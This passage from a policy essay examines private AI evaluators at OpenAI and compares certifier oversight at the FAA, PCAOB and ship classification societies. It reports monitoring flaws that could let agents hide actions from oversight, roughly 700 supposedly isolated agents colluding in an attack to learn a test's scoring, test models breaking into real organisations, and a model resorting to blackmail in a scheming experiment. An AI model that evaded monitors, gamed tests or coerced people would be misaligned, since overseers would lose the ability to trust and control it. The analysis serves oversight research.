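One idea under discussion was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect developers' secrets, but METR now has agreements with two developers and would have to give one up. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that the rule could leave a developer with none to invite. It would also prevent an evaluator from noticing that two developers had made the same mistake.

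Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers skipped a safety test. Under its terms at OpenAI, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The engineer may decide to say nothing. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, their colleagues will probably be more careful about talking to evaluators. All three researchers have criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

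### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This suggests that a small, skilled team can find important flaws within weeks when a developer gives it access.

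OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from METR and Redwood, who couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. The evidence was in OpenAI's internal records, so no outsider could have established this by asking a finished model questions.

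The investigation was rushed, however. Reuters reports that OpenAI first planned two days on site, which became six over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. To read everything in six days, three people would have had to read one message or file about every seven seconds. They instead relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who said the agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

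METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said that apart from the redactions they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. This is a serious finding about independence because it arose even though METR takes no money from AI companies. A common fund of the kind Kalkar and colleagues propose would take away a developer's power over fees, but an evaluator would still worry about being invited back unless it had a legal right of access.

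Government can already compel access after an incident. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order OpenAI to hand over records that METR had to ask for.

### When a test harms outsiders

Evaluators can also cause the kind of harm they are supposed to prevent. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests the company ran with Irregular. The tests went back as far as April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

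Anthropic blamed the way the tests had been set up. That fairly explains how the models reached real companies, but not who should have noticed. A developer may assume that a specialist security firm has isolated the test, while the firm assumes that the developer has checked. Contracts should name one of them as responsible for containment and require someone to confirm that the test is isolated before it starts.

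The accidents during testing also reduced evaluators' access, at least for a while. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations as part of a wider review of its safeguards.

The Great American AI Act could make such mistakes more likely. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, the draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If that protection covers claims by third parties, a hospital damaged by a badly isolated test couldn't sue the evaluator for negligence. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow established good practice and victims still have someone to sue. That is a better rule, particularly for firms that test AI systems' hacking abilities.

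### Skill, access or methods?

Government testers also have the skill to find flaws. In 2025 CAISI discovered two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Private evaluators' advantages over CAISI are probably higher pay and faster hiring.

Skilled people are still scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies four areas of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If six developers each hosted a team the size of METR's for every area, they would need 144 evaluators in total. Today's small non-profits would struggle to supply that many by 2028, when Illinois will start requiring yearly audits of large developers. Accenture might supply them sooner, if it can train them well and keep its other business with developers from influencing their work.

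Even with more people and better access, evaluators would have to work out what their test results mean. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised experiments on "scheming", in which researchers look for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute's complaint that many of these experiments rest on anecdotes and lack control conditions. In a well-known example, Anthropic's researchers built a fictional scenario and kept closing off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. The experiment showed that the model could behave this way, but gave little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

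Governments are trying to agree on better evaluation methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). But a discussion summarised by UK AISI left basic questions open, such as which measurements matter most and how much evaluators should reveal about their methods.

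Private evaluators looking for faults in AI systems are limited mainly by access. Two researchers with good access to OpenAI's systems found weaknesses that outsiders using only the finished product would probably have missed. The main obstacle to certifying that a model is safe is the lack of agreed methods. Even if a developer gave METR every file it owns, experts would still disagree about how much evidence justifies a pass. Private evaluators are therefore ready to investigate frontier developers if the law gives them access, but not to issue certificates that would give developers immunity from lawsuits.

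## Whether governments can supervise the bodies they rely on

A law that gives private evaluators access to frontier developers still needs officials who can tell when an evaluator has done a bad job. Critics such as Weil and Leicht doubt that governments will have such officials. A government that relies on private evaluators because it can't assess AI models itself may also be unable to assess the evaluators' work. If it added a second body to check the first, it would have the same difficulty supervising the second.

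The usual reply to this regress objection is that catching bad work takes less skill than doing good work. For example, a diner who can't cook can still notice that the chicken is raw. Officials can repeat a sample of a verifier's tests, compare two verifiers' results on the same model, or penalize verifiers for mistakes discovered later.

Suppose Birch, a hypothetical verifier, reports 1,000 test results and made up 100 of them. An official who repeats 30 tests at random has a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one fake. If Birch faked only the one result that mattered, the chance falls to 3 per cent. And if Birch honestly ran badly designed tests, the official will get the same numbers and miss the flaw in the design.

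Comparing verifiers' findings can reveal errors when they disagree, but two verifiers that learned the same methods may make the same mistake. Governments need proof of an error before they can punish it, and that proof often comes from an accident. They have used these approaches to supervise aircraft makers, accountants and ship inspectors, with mixed results.

### Boeing's employees as FAA inspectors

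The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing they work in a separate unit under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which began in 2009. They check designs against the regulations, inspect finished aircraft and issue certificates. Boeing pays them, while the FAA audits the unit and can take back any function it has delegated. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, defends the arrangement on the grounds that the government would otherwise have to "build a second Boeing" to redo the company's work.

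The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know it existed. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

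The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, describes how warnings failed to reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013 one of them agreed not to present MCAS as a new function. Presenting it as new would have meant more certification work and pilot training.

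Some of this was allowed under the rules. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". The FAA had its own specialists, but their expertise was of little use when FAA managers overruled them and sided with Boeing, as sometimes happened.

The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is an example of the regress objection, because officials who didn't understand the system couldn't know which questions to ask. The House committee found that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing, and Leicht fears the same would happen with AI.

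The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates certain reviews of new critical features, its own staff must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and must limit interference from their managers. These changes are sensible because they focus the government's attention on new features and on what manufacturers might prefer not to mention.

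### Taking the job back

The FAA had already taken over some of the unit's work. From November 2019, only FAA staff could give each finished 737 MAX its final approval, called an airworthiness certificate. The agency extended this rule to the 787 in February 2022 because of production defects.

In August 2023 FAA officials drafted a request to return the authority to Boeing. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the official who wrote it believed that the quality of Boeing's aircraft was steadily improving. But the inspector general's staff analysed the same official's data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per final inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had done only three inspections for the 787. The agency claimed to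 have criteria for returning the authority but couldn't produce them.

In January 2024, while the request was still awaiting approval from senior officials, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. A photograph from Boeing's factory showed the plug in place after a repair, without bolts in three visible locations. The FAA kept the certificates and stopped Boeing from increasing 737 production.

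View from the Wing points out that the airline received this aircraft while the FAA itself was issuing the certificates. The public inspectors who had replaced the private ones did not catch the missing bolts. A final inspection comes after thousands of assembly steps, when a cabin wall may well be hiding the evidence.

The FAA also audited Boeing and its suppliers during production, completing more than 300 audits in three years when its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to check based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom came unannounced or outside the first shift on weekdays. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the inspectors' system recorded that a process had been checked only if an inspector found a fault.

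Inspectors also accepted poor explanations. At least three times, they let Boeing attribute a supplier's repeated faults to "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". According to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), a special FAA audit after the door-plug accident recorded 23 examples of Boeing employees failing to follow processes or lacking proficiency.

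The FAA was more careful the next time it tried to let Boeing issue the certificates again. From September 2025, the two issued them in alternate weeks, which the FAA expected would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). The agency let Boeing raise production of the 737 MAX that October but kept inspectors in the factories (Fortune, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA described its findings and Boeing's as "comparable" and let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

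This was a much better test than the one in 2023. Its weakness, which Gujarat's repeat pollution readings didn't share, was that Boeing and the FAA were inspecting different aircraft. Similar numbers of findings could mean that both were doing well or that both were missing the same faults. The announcement gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were.

### From peer review to public inspection

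Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly supervised each other. Every three years, a large firm had another firm review its procedures under a programme run by the profession, and no large firm ever failed a review. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Around the new year, Deloitte finished reviewing Andersen and gave it a clean report.

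Peer reviewers had expertise but no reason to be harsh, since they might themselves be reviewed the next year. Congress replaced the system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation whose members the SEC appoints. A government agency now supervises a body that supervises the auditors who check companies' accounts.

The board's inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. They choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, which is easier than repeating the audit. The board publishes the failings it finds in individual audits. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within a year.

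Inspections also depend on surprise. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees. They then went back over some of the working papers for those audits. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million fine in 2019.

The board's staff reported at least one serious failing in 29 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2020, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement in the 2025 inspections across a broad range of firms. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) says results also improved in the August reports on the six largest firms.

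These rates let outsiders compare firms. The board interviewed more than 250 chairs of the committees that oversee companies' auditors, and many found deficiency trends and comparisons between firms useful, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. But the rates don't describe the average audit, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones, and a failing doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

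Research on whether inspections improve audits is fairly encouraging. Some foreign governments refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect local firms that audited US-listed companies. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Governments didn't refuse access at random, but the two groups showed no such difference before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspections caused the change.

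In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the board began inspecting their auditors, a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

### A supervisor under new management

The board's independence has weakened since 2025. Its chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 cases that the board and the SEC brought against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before. The board brought 37 of them, about 31 before Williams left and around six in the last five months of the year.

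In January 2026 the SEC named a new chair and three new members to the board. The chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects, before retiring in 2019. The SEC's own chairman, Paul Atkins, said he expected "a new day" of "sensible, efficient oversight" (SEC 2026). A long career at an inspected firm provides expertise that an outsider would need years to acquire, but it also makes industry capture more plausible.

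The SEC also cut the board's budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent. In the SEC (2026) announcement, Atkins called the fee that pays for most of the budget a tax on companies and brokers. The fee protects the board from having to please individual audit firms, but it offers little protection from politics because the SEC approves the amount every year.

Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that the chair, Logothetis, plans to change how inspections work and to revise a new standard on audit firms' quality controls. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) adds that inspections may concentrate more on those controls, and that the board has delayed the standard. Focusing on controls could save effort if good controls reliably produce good audits. However, the breast implant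 maker PIP sold fraudulent implants while its quality management system was certified, which is a reason for inspectors to keep checking individual audit files too.

It is too early to say that inspections have weakened. The deficiency rate began falling in 2024, before any of these changes, which suggests that auditors did improve. But the rate will be harder to interpret from now on, because better audits and less thorough inspections would both lower it.

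### The Erika, the Prestige and port inspectors

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that is responsible for its safety. Many of these flag states have large registers and few surveyors of their own, so they rely on classification societies. These are private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, that write technical rules for ships, survey them and issue certificates. The shipowner chooses and pays the society and can switch to another.

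In December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker flying the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Corrosion had weakened its hull. RINA, an Italian classification society, had certified the ship as fit to sail after its owner switched from another society in 1998. A French court convicted RINA in 2008 for carelessly renewing the ship's certificate, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

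The Prestige, a 26-year-old Bahamian-flagged tanker, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had certified it. Spain sued the bureau in New York and lost in 2012 because it couldn't show that the bureau had been reckless. As with PIP, courts in two countries treated similar failures by certifiers differently, and the cases took about a decade.

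France and Spain suffered the damage but had chosen neither the flag nor the classification society. Such countries have some control over foreign ships that call at their ports. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding, European countries and Canada inspect these ships, whatever certificates they carry. They now carry out about 17,000 inspections a year and can detain a dangerous ship until its owner fixes it.

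When inspectors detain a ship for a fault that they decide its classification society should have caught, they count the detention against that society. The Paris group publishes the results and rates each society's performance. Since 2011, a ship's risk rating, which determines how often inspectors board it, has depended partly on its society's record. A shipowner who chooses a lenient society may therefore face more inspections and delays. This partly reverses the usual incentive to shop for leniency, and no society has to be closed down.

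Inspections also seem to make ships safer. In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff analysed Swedish records and found that an inspection reduced the number of faults at the next one by 63 per cent. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a ship in unusually bad condition on one visit will often look better on the next. Large tanker spills have become much rarer since the 1990s, but the move to double hulls probably explains much of the decline.

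Port inspections are limited too, because inspectors usually have only a few hours on board and rarely get inside the tanks where corrosion damages the ship. Port inspectors had examined the Erika before it sank. The EU therefore also supervises classification societies directly. Its maritime safety agency, created after the sinking, inspects the societies' offices and surveys, and the European Commission can fine them or withdraw their recognition.

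### What a supervisor needs

Supervision worked better where officials examined the underlying product or file themselves and published how often each private body had been wrong. It also required experts who could argue with the people they were checking, and a believable threat to take the work away from a private body.

| | Boeing's certifiers | Company auditors | Classification societies | California's AI verifiers |
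|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent re-checks | Yes, but poorly targeted | Inspectors examine a sample of audits | Port inspectors examine the ships | None required so far |
| Published error rates | No | Yes, by firm | Yes, by society | None required so far |
| Experts on the public side | Yes, though managers overruled some | Yes | Yes in many ports, few in many flag states | Still to be hired |
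| Taking the work away | One function at a time | Legal, but risky with four dominant firms | Other societies can take over | The state can end a designation |

The threat to withdraw the work is weakest where private bodies have few competitors. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms audited nearly all large American companies. In 2005 prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, but they settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large audit firms. The FAA had an easier choice with Boeing. It could take back the job of issuing final certificates for Boeing's aircraft without closing the company's whole certification unit, but only because it had inspectors to do the work.

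These cases partly answer the regress objection by showing that outsiders can supervise experts, though doing so is expensive and requires experts of their own. The PCAOB's budget is more than three times what the Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI each year, and the PCAOB's inspectors can rely on accounting standards that took decades to develop.

### What AI law provides so far

California's two laws mainly provide the power to withdraw approval. But an official who sees only an IVO's annual report is unlikely to discover that its tests are bad. The Government Operations Agency mostly handles state administration, so it will have to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models. The criteria due in May 2027 could still require re-checks and published results, and probably should. Illinois has less time to experiment, since its yearly audits become compulsory in 2028.

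The FRONTIER Act would put licensing in the Commerce Department, which already has CAISI's testers. Those testers could repeat some of an IVO's tests if Congress funded enough staff. In Europe, the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, which makes it the closest equivalent in AI law to a port inspector, but it has no duty to rate private evaluators based on its findings.

Other governments could follow the ports' example and test models themselves, without waiting for the developer's home country. If a model is sold in twenty countries, regulators in all twenty could test it. If several did, and published their results under the name of the verifier that had approved the model, lenient verifiers would be easier to identify. However, the regulators would need access to more than the public version, and a small country may not be able to insist on that.

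### Learning from very few disasters

Ports can rate classification societies because ships often have faults. Suppose one society's ships have a detention rate of 1 per cent and another's have a rate of 3 per cent. After 2,000 inspections of each society's ships, the first should have about 20 detentions and the second about 60, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain.

AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to compare verifiers this way, and a clean record proves little even about the industry as a whole. Suppose six developers each operate for five years without a catastrophe, for a total of 30 years of experience. Even if each developer had a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, so officials couldn't confidently rule out a risk that nobody would accept. Even in aviation, which has far more experience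 to draw on, the 737 MAX flew for 17 months before its first fatal crash.

A supervisor has to learn from smaller failures. It can count how often repeat tests contradict a verifier's findings, how often the verifier misses flaws planted as a test, and how many near misses occur at developers the verifier has approved. None of these counts directly measures the chance of a catastrophe.

Near misses are useful only if companies report them. The FAA waives civil penalties when a manufacturer promptly discloses an accidental violation and fixes its cause. Boeing disclosed about 63 per cent of its nearly 1,100 violations in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. But inspectors couldn't easily identify repeat violations in the FAA's database, so they relied on memory, and similar problems kept coming back. California already collects reports of some serious AI incidents from developers. If each report also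 named the verifier that had last assessed the model, the state could begin counting what each verifier had missed.
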